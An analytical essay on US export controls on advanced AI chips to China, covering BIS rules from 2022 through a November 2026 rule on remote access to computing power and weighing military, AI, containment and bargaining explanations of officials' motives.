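Only the January 2025 position depended on a forecast about AI. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that in the diffusion rule, BIS presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese customers would lead to an illegal export of model weights, so a cloud company had to be careful about training large models for them. BIS reopened this gap in the controls when it dropped the rule in May 2025. The November 2026 rule closes much of the gap, at a lower threshold and without the forecast.

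If we ignore the rule's claims about the future, almost all of its reasons remain. It rests on the second type of reason and on military reasons taken from earlier rules. Someone who thought AI would stop improving in 2027 could still support it, provided they already supported the ban on selling the same chips to China.

### What does "super intelligence" mean?

In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. Without context, a reader might take BIS's phrase "super intelligence chips" as a strong forecast that such systems are close enough to need their own hardware rules.

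Officials used "Super Intelligence" (SI) as a name for artificial intelligence in general, not for a more advanced future kind. VOA told its readers that the phrase means what people commonly call artificial intelligence. The chips concerned are those in entries 3A090 and 4A090, including the H100, which companies have used for years to translate text and recommend videos. BIS counts shopping recommenders as "SI tools". Holland & Knight, following the new vocabulary, describes the deleted entry 4E091 as a control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights", although BIS wrote it in January 2025 to control the weights of AI models.

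BIS adopted the term "super intelligence" during 2026. In its January rule on the H200, it still cited the benefits of "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Ten months later, Commerce called the United States the leader in "advanced computing and super intelligence technology". This is much the same claim with a new name for the technology. Commerce does not say in the new wording that AI has reached or will soon reach a higher level.

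The change makes other statements harder to interpret. VOA reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, said the rule would protect American leadership in the race for super intelligence. In 2025 this would have sounded like Ritchie Torres's claim that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. By November 2026 it may have meant only leadership in AI. Identifying the fifth type of reason in later documents therefore requires a date or a described ability, because officials may now use the word without expecting either.

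### The formal end of the diffusion rule

The November rule removes the diffusion rule's country groups, special data center authorizations, license exceptions and control on weights. BIS wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The rescission therefore changed little for exporters, and *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* says that it mostly formalizes the existing position.

But leaving an unenforced rule in the regulations had caused trouble. Earlier in 2026, exporters asked BIS whether the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* (The Independent, Uganda) quotes the reply, "The answer is yes." Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said Chinese companies had very likely been buying the chips at scale before that, and that this had been legal because BIS hadn't made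 clear which rules it was enforcing. Nvidia said it had been following the clarified rules all along.

So BIS had a good administrative reason to replace the text, whatever it thought about AI. The long delay is also some evidence that officials did not believe the next year or two would decide who led in AI. That belief would have given them a strong reason not to leave rented computing power largely unrestricted from May 2025 to November 2026.

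### Why November 2026?

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its drafting. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule. There was other evidence of a disagreement that month, concerning Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that the decision was up to Commerce. When reporters asked Trump about it on the day BIS released the rule, he said there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more willing to risk a confrontation, and that both were acceptable.

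The matter had become much more public the week before, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman. The New York Times reported that US authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited her, a report China rejects. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says she is linked to Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council under President Biden, said the controversy had driven the rule.

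Doshi's explanation accounts for the rule's release date better than for its contents. The rule is 132 pages long, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it long-awaited, so officials can hardly have drafted it in a week. It is more likely that Treasury and the National Security Council had already been pressing for something like it, and that the scandal weakened the officials who were holding it back.

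Trump also left for Asia on the day of the release and was due to hold talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on Thursday, November 19, the day the rule took effect. A new restriction might have given him something to bargain with. It might equally have annoyed Xi for no benefit, which is presumably what the "friendlier" side feared. Trump's remarks that day don't resolve this. He told reporters that "selling the other chips is a good thing", meaning those below the most advanced.

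All three explanations are about politics inside Washington or between Washington and Beijing, and none involves a new estimate of how quickly AI is improving.

### Can BIS regulate renting?

ECRA lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of items, and it isn't obvious that renting out computing power is any of these. According to WilmerHale, BIS previously advised companies that it wasn't, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

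BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments. A seller who sends 1,000 H100s to Thailand is clearly exporting something, and BIS has long required licenses based on what an exporter knows about how an item will be used. The 2022 rule did this for chips going into Chinese supercomputers. On this view, BIS still regulates the chip, and renting it out matters only as a use of the chip.

The argument is weaker for chips that have been running in a Thai data center for two years, because nothing crosses a border or changes hands when a new Chinese customer logs in. BIS answers that a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one is itself a "transfer (in-country)". WilmerHale adds that BIS didn't identify which prohibition the licenses for existing data centers would lift.

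BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also counts against its claim to this power. The bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would have granted the power explicitly, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency thought it needed a new law. The opposite inference is also possible, since agencies sometimes try to avoid arguments by asking Congress to confirm a power they believe they have.

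BIS is least convincing when it claims that its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" from China always covered data centers where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. That control has no minimum size, so on BIS's reading it would apply to a data center with only 100 H100s if a Chinese company used 60 of them. But when a commenter warned that China might rent enough computing power to amount to a supercomputer, BIS replied in October 2023 that it was concerned and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response," as quoted by Mondaq. BIS could have believed that its rule covered majority use while it was still considering ordinary renting, but few cloud companies would have guessed that from the reply. BIS now wants violators to report themselves, so a company that relied on the earlier advice has to decide whether to report something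 it thought was legal.

A court may never resolve this. ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review and the *Esquel* decision mean a challenger would have to show that BIS broke a clear prohibition, and the absence of any mention of renting probably doesn't amount to one. A forecast about AI wouldn't help either side, because the dispute is over what counts as an export or transfer.

### Reactions to December 2026

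In Congress, Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a message that America was serious about closing loopholes that China had "been exploiting for years". His reason concerned enforcement, as did most members' reasons for the export control bills.

The day after the release, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the rule violated understandings between the two countries. He promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests but didn't name any. Countries that host the data centers also have reason to worry. BIS wrote that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or stricter export rules. Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

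Companies have until January 18, 2027 to comment formally. Their lawyers have concentrated on cost and uncertainty. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells data centers in allied countries that the rule doesn't ban American chips but may affect their existing customers. According to *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, the main open questions include what BIS will consider in its case-by-case review of a data center's application, and what happens to a data center that has applied but has no license when the 90 days run out.

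## Which explanation of the controls fits the evidence best?

No single motive explains all the chip controls. The rules of 2022 to 2024 look most like the work of White House officials who wanted to limit China's AI, supported by colleagues who worried mainly about its military. Concern about AI explains the diffusion rule even better than it explains those earlier rules. Since 2025, trade bargaining and the interests of chip companies have explained more than concern about either AI or China's military.

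Analysts have proposed four main accounts of what officials were really trying to do. The accounts overlap, and some writers hold more than one.

### China's armed forces

In the military account, officials meant what BIS wrote in its preambles. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) is the fullest defense of this view. Martijn Rasser is a former CIA officer, and Kevin Wolf ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017. They point out that the United States had for decades banned sales to China of anything designed for weapons. The only items left to restrict were commercial ones that help a country build modern weapons indirectly, such as the machines that make chips for the computers that design missiles. In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, whose law firm represents many of the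 affected companies, also said that nothing in the rule indicated a purely economic aim.

The best argument for this account is that a narrower ban had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon server processors to the National University of Defense Technology. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that shell companies helped the Chinese military evade the ban and the university built new supercomputers with the latest Xeons. According to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, Chinese government and military agencies openly asked in procurement records for American chips for surveillance and military supercomputing. That is better evidence than BIS published in 2022 for its claims about military AI.

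If military use were the only concern, BIS would probably have controlled the chips that weapons laboratories and arms makers use, including older ones, and the equipment for making them. It would probably have covered China and the countries whose traders resell to it, exempted buyers who could prove they had no military ties, and issued new rules in response to new evidence of military use.

### A bet on AI

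Since leaving office, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra have given roughly the AI account, in which a small White House group pushed for the controls because of its beliefs about AI and computing power, and the government explained the controls in military terms. Some outsiders agree. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and historian of the AI company DeepMind, said in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that the Biden team imposed the controls because it was taking AI seriously before ChatGPT.

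Allen reached a similar conclusion in October 2022, writing that the policy showed the administration believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI". His main evidence was that officials intended to hold the chip limits constant. But he also took military-civil fusion seriously as the reason for applying the controls to all of China. In Time's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, he described the aim as preventing "a military AI revolution in China", which combines both accounts.

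Officials with this motive would have controlled the chips that train large models, but not hardware poorly suited to training. They would have had little interest in controlling equipment that makes chips for washing machines. They would have extended the controls to any country where Chinese developers could buy or rent computing power, and timed new rules according to advances in AI and AI chips.

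### Holding China back

According to the containment account, the United States wants to slow China's technology and economy in general and uses security as an excuse. This is close to Beijing's position. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* reports that China criticized the October 2022 controls in diplomatic meetings and brought a case at the World Trade Organization.

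On the left, New Left Review's *Circuits of War* called the rule a declaration of world war. It quoted Martin Wolf, a Financial Times columnist who usually supports American policy, as writing that "the aim is clearly to slow China's economic development." The essay exaggerates the rule's scope by claiming that Chinese factories would need special licenses for the chips in Apple's phones and GM's cars. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* makes a more careful version of the argument, describing an attempt to trap China in "permanent subordination".

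The argument has force because advanced chips are useful to almost every industry, and because Sullivan had asked for the largest possible lead without saying when it could end. To a Chinese company, such a policy is hard to distinguish from a plan to hold its industry back for good. But the controls' effects are weak evidence of the motives behind them. In *"An Act of War"* (Palmer 2023), a New York Times Magazine article, the former trade official Emily Kilcrease says that the areas where Washington decided China should not advance "happen to be" those that will power future growth. Her wording is compatible with officials having foreseen and accepted the economic harm without seeking it.

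Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a Carnegie Endowment report (2026). The officials said they aimed to coexist with China while competing with it, but Chivvis and Hsia concluded that the controls went beyond military technology. They think the administration wanted to keep an outsized advantage in general-purpose technology, especially advanced computing, because it believed that superiority would compound over time. This is a narrower kind of containment, aimed at computing rather than the whole Chinese economy.

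A government that wanted to contain China's economy would have restricted many kinds of chips, including those in phones and cars, and given Chinese civilian buyers few exemptions. It would have especially targeted equipment for older chips, because those make up most of what Chinese factories produce. It would have restricted friendly countries only if they helped China evade the rules, and would have acted when Chinese firms were close to catching up.

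### Votes, sales and trade talks

The bargaining account attributes the controls to domestic politics, corporate interests and negotiations with China. Soon after the 2022 rule, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked whether its timing had more to do with the midterm elections than with sound policy, or whether officials wanted to encourage chipmakers to move production home under the new CHIPS Act. The Carnegie Endowment report gives this suspicion some support, saying that some people in the administration and Congress were tempted to inflate the threat from China to justify higher budgets.

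The strongest case concerns the period since 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay in critical political economy, describes a split between national security officials, who see a long struggle with the Chinese Communist Party, and technology executives, who need foreign customers to keep growing. It describes David Sacks as the leader of the companies' side and credits Jensen Huang's personal lobbying with persuading Trump to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China.

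If bargaining drove the controls, we would expect the rules to spare sales that matter to influential companies and allies, including equipment for making older chips, which American toolmakers want to sell. We would also expect officials to act around elections, summits and trade talks, and to reverse themselves when the other side offers something.

### Checking the predictions

The table compares these predictions with what BIS did. A "no" in the last column means that several accounts explain the fact about equally well, so the fact helps little in choosing between them.

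| Fact | Military | AI | Containment | Bargaining | Helps to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2022–24** | | | | | |
| Chip limits catch AI data center chips but spare game consoles and ordinary server processors | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| License needed for every buyer in China, even American-owned data centers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Later rules cover more countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
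| Softer terms for foreign-owned chip factories in China | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| First rule issued in October 2022 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Most equipment for older chips still on sale to China | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers controlled, however old the chips their tools make | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | A little |
| **Diffusion rule** | | | | | |
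| Limits on friendly countries' largest clusters and on closed model weights | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Since 2025** | | | | | |
| H20 sales stopped in April 2025 and allowed in July | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| H200 allowed, better chips still banned | No | No | Partly | Yes | A little |
| Limits on rented computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

### The rules of 2022 to 2024

Intel's Xeon processors are a good test of the military account. The Chinese military used them to get around the 2015 ban, so an official who mainly feared weapons laboratories had good reason to stop their sale to China. But their performance was far below the 2022 limits, and BIS continued to rely on controls on named buyers and known uses, which had already failed. BIS may have avoided a wider ban because it would have cut off ordinary office servers across China. Even so, it chose to give up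 sales to China only for the chips best suited to AI.

Neither the military nor the containment account easily explains how the controls treated equipment for older chips. Allen notes that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity rose from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021, overwhelmingly in older technology. Those chips go into cars, household appliances and, according to Rasser and Wolf, certain defense systems. A government trying to slow the Chinese economy or weaken its military would have had good reason to restrict this capacity. BIS mostly left it alone, and Wolf told Schneider and Zhang that the agency clearly meant to protect the global supply of such chips. The host of ChinaTalk later told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began.

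Two exceptions are the best evidence for containment. The first concerns the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which had begun mass production of 14-nanometer chips that year, eight years after Intel. BIS blocked even older, less advanced equipment for SMIC's 14-nanometer plant. Allen took this as an attempt to put the production line out of business, which would have pushed China below the level it had already reached.

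The other exception is the ban on American parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. Rasser and Wolf say that it applied regardless of which generation of chip the machine would make, so a Chinese firm developing tools for washing machine chips would lose its American parts too. That goes well beyond AI or weapons, but Allen saw a purpose that also fits other accounts. A company that learns to build simple machines may later build advanced ones, and China could then escape the rest of the controls. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* concludes that the measures together were meant to limit China's development in microelectronics for the foreseeable future. The containment account is fairly convincing for this one industry, though officials could have wanted to hold it back because of AI.

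The widening of the controls does not necessarily show growing ambition, because officials who find a gap tend to close it, whatever they wanted the original rule to do. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes that controls also expanded over time under CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc.

### Why October 2022?

Almost every account explains the timing of the controls. New Left Review noted that BIS acted days before the Chinese Communist Party's congress, and the midterm elections were a month away. But the restrictions on Nvidia and AMD had become public on September 1, and Buchanan's group had been working on the policy since 2021. Officials probably did not choose the policy to influence either event, though they may have hurried the last few weeks of work.

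Rasser and Wolf give more practical reasons. Nvidia was about to ship the much better H100, Chinese chipmakers were expanding using American products, and talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments, which had begun when Biden took office, had not produced an agreement. These would have mattered to officials who cared about AI, weapons or China's chip industry.

They also discuss an objection that people who believed in continued scaling should have taken seriously. The computing power needed for a final training run was doubling about every ten months, which makes six doublings in five years:

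2^6 = 64

A stock of chips large enough to train a leading model in October 2022 would therefore provide about one sixty-fourth of the computing power a leading model would need in October 2027. An official who trusted this trend and didn't expect decisive AI before then could have waited, because the chips China bought in the meantime would soon be too few and a later ban would hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf defended acting at once partly because they doubted the trend would last, since researchers had strong incentives to find methods that need less computing power.

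The hurry to impose the controls could reflect a belief that decisive AI was near, or doubt that scaling would continue. It could also reflect concern about chip factories, which take years to build and whose equipment stays useful much longer than a stock of chips.

Another source of urgency had little to do with AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Biden's team concluded in its first months that the United States risked falling behind China technologically by 2030, and that China might defeat it militarily before the end of the decade. The team called the 2020s the "decisive decade" of the competition. An official who believed this had a specific time frame in mind even without an AI timeline.

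### How officials can agree for different reasons

Wolf told Schneider and Zhang that rules sometimes end up inconsistent when several departments have to approve them. In a hypothetical case, the White House wants to limit China's AI, the Energy Department wants to slow China's work on nuclear weapons, and the State Department wants to keep South Korea's goodwill. All three can accept a ban on data center chips that gives Korean-owned factories in China easier terms, and all three can sign a preamble about weapons.

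A rule made this way has no single motive, but we can still ask what would have happened without each of its motives. Without the belief in computing power, BIS would probably have tightened its controls on supercomputers and weapons laboratories, but it would have had little apparent reason to stop every Chinese retailer from buying an A100. Without the military reason, the departments might never have agreed, and BIS would have found it harder to defend the rule to allies. The Dutch government was willing to block items for military users, but according to Rasser and Wolf, it apparently found the threat from general chipmaking tools too indirect.

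There is direct evidence of disagreement within the administration over the policy. Its slogan, "small yard, high fence", referred to strict controls on a few technologies, but a former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment researchers that it meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration". The Treasury Department believed that China would respond by making its own chips. Supporters of the controls answered with research showing that China lacked the expertise to build the necessary equipment. The two sides were arguing about whether the controls would work, and they didn't need to agree on what AI would become to do so.

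Mallaby, an example from outside government, recalled on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that he wrote a long newspaper essay in favor of the 2022 policy. Yet he calls the belief that the first country to build AGI wins the race a "delusion".

The AI account relies heavily on the memories of a few officials, and Chivvis and Hsia warn that their own interviews may include "self-aggrandizements". The thresholds are better evidence, because BIS set them before anyone knew how the bet on AI would turn out. They show that someone wanted to control AI hardware, but not how powerful that person expected AI to become.

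### The diffusion rule

Of the four motives, only a concern with AI itself can explain the most unusual parts of the diffusion rule, such as the one-year gap it imposed even on trustworthy companies. A plan to contain China would not have involved antagonizing Poland and Switzerland. Industrial interests don't explain the rule either, since Nvidia and Oracle were among its fiercest opponents.

Phenomenal World suggests a different motive. It describes the Trump administration's plan to export American AI as a simplified version of the diffusion rule, because both asserted American zones of influence. If the United States wanted to dominate AI everywhere, not just in China, that would explain why BIS kept the largest data centers at home and made other governments negotiate for more chips. It would not explain why the cluster limits and the weight control both singled out the newest models.

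Politics does explain the publication date. Officials had a week left in office, and their successors could ignore an unfinished draft more easily than a published rule.

### The rules since 2025

From 2025 on, the bargaining account fits the evidence best of the four, mainly because of the H20. Officials cited a risk when they stopped H20 sales in April, then allowed them again in July with no public sign that the risk had changed. In the meantime, Huang had lobbied the president, and the United States had come to need Chinese magnets, which Lutnick openly linked to the sales.

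The reversal was hard to predict from public statements. Phenomenal World reports that when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to propose giving China access to leading American AI hardware. The companies exerted their influence in private, so it does not appear in their official comments.

The policy that officials defended with their strategic argument about Chinese dependence also served Nvidia's commercial interests, which makes the officials' sincerity hard to judge. An official who cared only about market share would not have asked for 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue, as the government did. The request is evidence that revenue mattered too, though it doesn't prove that the strategic argument was insincere.

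Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, called the policy since 2025 "incoherent" on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He said the Trump administration had issued no updates to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which Biden officials had revised regularly. McGuire is defending his own work, but the record of reversals supports his description. The policy would be inconsistent in this way if each decision depended on who had last persuaded the president.

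Still, companies did not always win. The April 2025 restriction cost Nvidia billions of dollars, its best chips remain off limits to China, and the November 2026 rule threatens sales to foreign data centers. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council pressed for that rule while a scandal was weakening Nvidia's position in Washington. Security officials and companies are evidently still fighting over the controls. This fits Phenomenal World's account of a divided government better than the simpler view that industry controls policy.

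### What documents would settle it?

Most of the evidence that could decide between the accounts is still secret. These records would be the most useful:

- **Memos to Sullivan from 2021 and 2022.** If Buchanan's group argued mainly from scaling laws, the AI account is right about where the policy began. If the memos start with missiles and supercomputers, the officials' later memories are misleading.
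- **Working papers on the thresholds.** These would show which chips BIS meant to catch, and whether anyone proposed a limit based on 64-bit calculations or on server processors, which would have suited a military aim better.
- **Treasury's estimates of the harm to China's economy.** The figures matter less than the column they are in. If officials counted slower Chinese growth as a benefit, the containment account is much stronger. If they counted it as a cost or a risk of retaliation, it is weaker.
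- **Intelligence reports on Chinese military use of AI chips.** Rasser and Wolf say that most details of the military case are classified. Proof that the armed forces were buying large numbers of A100s in 2022 would help the military account a great deal.
- **Instructions to American trade negotiators in 2025.** A note offering the H20 in return for magnets, written before July, would all but prove the bargaining account for that decision. Records of Huang's meetings with Trump would show what he asked for and when.

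Some of these papers may appear within a few years. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request records from Biden's White House starting in January 2030, although a president can keep some categories, including confidential advice, closed for up to 12 years. Records from Trump's second term will open to requests in January 2034. Classified intelligence reports could take much longer to be released.
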